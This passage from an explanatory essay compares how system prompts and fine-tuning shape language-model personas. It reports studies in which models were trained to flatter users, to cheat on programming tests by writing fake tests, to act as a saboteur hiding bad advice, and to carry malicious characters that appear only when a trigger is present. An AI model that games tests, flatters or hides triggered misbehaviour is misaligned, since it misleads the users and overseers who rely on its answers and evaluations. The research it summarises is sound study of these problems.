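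Prompts can also influence what a model learns in training. Zhao and colleagues, whose goblin experiment made OpenAI's account of the Nerdy personality more plausible, propose a theory of when behaviour learned under one prompt spreads to others. In their Persona Hierarchy Model, a default persona influences a model's answers under every prompt, and particular prompts also activate local personas. If the training prompt activates a persona close to the default, training changes the part it shares with the default, and the behaviour spreads. If the persona is very different, training mostly changes the part specific to that prompt, and the behaviour stays with that prompt.

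To test this, they taught two small models four behaviours, including flattery and cheating on programming tests. They trained a separate copy of each model for every combination of behaviour and system prompt, using 15 prompts, which made 120 trained models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default position. Afterwards, they subtracted the behaviour's average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. A large difference means the behaviour appeared mainly under the prompt used in training.

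As the theory predicts, behaviours learned under more distant prompts were more confined to those prompts, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. When Qwen learned to cheat under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it cheated 69.0% of the time under that prompt and 69.5% under others.

They then reduced the persona's distance from the default directly, by training Qwen to answer under a playful mentor prompt as it would with no prompt. Afterwards they taught it to cheat under the mentor prompt. Cheating was 18.5 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others without the first step, but the difference disappeared when the step was included. For goblins, the same step only reduced the difference from 61.9 points to 51.3, so distance from the default does not fully explain the difference.

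Another experiment in the same paper compares prompts with training more directly. Qwen3-4B had to label requests with one word, ACCEPT or REFUSE. After being trained to accept harmful requests, it accepted all of them without a system prompt, and a prompt telling it to refuse them reduced this to 26.2%. Before this training, the model accepted none without a prompt, and a malicious prompt raised this to 76.1%. Each prompt changed most of the model's answers, but not all. A one-word label is much easier to change than a long reply, so these figures may not apply to real conversations.

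In a third experiment, reinforcement learning had taught Qwen to cheat on programming problems by supplying its own fake test. A prompt that prohibited cheating had no visible effect. Qwen cheated in 53.6% of answers under that prompt, compared with 49.8% under its training prompt. A prompt may therefore fail to suppress a trained habit.

Developers who plan for it can train a model to show a behaviour mainly under one prompt. Zhao and colleagues penalised changes to the model's answers under its default prompt. The rate of cheating learned under the helpful assistant prompt then fell from 69.5% to 10.7% under other prompts, but remained at 74.2% under the training prompt.

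### Warmth by prompt and by fine-tuning

The best direct comparisons of the same trait produced by prompting and by training concern warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on 1,617 conversations after rewriting the replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. The warm models' error rate on factual and medical questions was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief.

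The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) gives detailed results for two of the models when a system prompt asked for the same kind of warmth. The table shows how accuracy changed from the original model, in percentage points.

| Model and question | Warm system prompt | Warm fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, plain question | −4.1 | −9.7 |
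| Qwen-32B, user states a false belief | −9.3 | −13.2 |
| Qwen-32B, sad user states a false belief | −10.3 | −27.5 |
| Llama-70B, plain question | +4.4 | −4.8 |
| Llama-70B, user states a false belief | +0.5 | −4.5 |
| Llama-70B, sad user states a false belief | −3.7 | −10.2 |

Fine-tuning produced a worse result than the prompt for both models in all 18 versions of the questions, which varied in emotions, relationships and stakes. The prompt may have made the models less warm than fine-tuning did, which would explain some of the difference.

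The results for flattery are different. When the user stated a false belief, the original models became less accurate too, but the warm models lost more accuracy. Averaged over the versions of the questions, Qwen's extra loss was 6.3 points with the prompt and 6.4 with fine-tuning, while Llama's was 2.7 and 1.3. The fine-tuned models made more mistakes overall than the prompted ones, but they were not clearly more likely to give way to a user who was wrong.

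Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate for reasons unrelated to warmth. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained three smaller models on similar conversations, both in their original tone and in a warm one. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by 9 points with either tone. Its mathematics score fell by 14 points with the original tone and rose by 2 with the warm one.

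Ibrahim and colleagues had tried to rule out this explanation by training three of their models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates rose by 3 points at most and sometimes fell by as much as 13. The two results may differ because Shi and colleagues used smaller models and about ten times as many conversations. If so, some of the increase in errors that seems to come from training a persona is due to the particular training method.

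Shi and colleagues also found that a warm prompt could have larger and less consistent effects than training. The prompt halved Llama-3.1-8B's score on medical reasoning, from 43.4% to 21.7%, but raised its mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%. Warm fine-tuning changed each score by only about 2 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that the detailed prompt helped the model organise its reasoning in mathematics.

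Neither prompting nor fine-tuning eliminated Llama's flattery. In a test where the model could agree with the user or not, the original version agreed about 96% of the time. The best of eight prompts reduced this to 77.2%, and the best fine-tuned version reduced it to about 90%.

### Trained characters under attack

All the comparisons of warmth used single questions, so they show how much damage a persona did but not how long the persona lasted. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested firmness more directly by trying to make models drop their characters. They trained three small models to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model received these in its system prompt and wrote example replies, and the researchers trained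 the small models to favor those replies over their own. The small models then wrote about their new characters and talked to copies of themselves, and the researchers trained them on those texts as well.

Maiya and colleagues found that trained characters withstood attempts to break them better than characters produced by a system prompt or by adjusting activations. This is the strongest direct support for the claim that prompted personas are less firm, although it comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The trained characters also showed little or no loss on common tests of ability. But Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models mostly passed such tests too, and still made more factual errors in conversation.

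Firmness is an advantage only if the character is a good one. One of the 11 personas was a saboteur who hides bad advice behind a helpful manner, and a developer would not want it to persist when a user objects. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to have malicious characters complied with harmful requests suited to those characters much more often than the original models did. Some versions showed the character only when the input contained a trigger and otherwise still refused most such requests, so an ordinary test could easily have missed the problem. A malicious line in a prompt is easier to find, at least for someone who can read the whole prompt.

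A bad prompt is also quicker to correct than a fault in the weights, which is why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy prompt. Restoring an earlier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is faster than retraining, but it also removes any improvements that came with the update.

Fading offers less protection than quick correction. In the experiments it took dozens of exchanges, but on X a user can tag Grok once and get a public reply. The system prompt has its full effect on that reply, and the user may never send another message.
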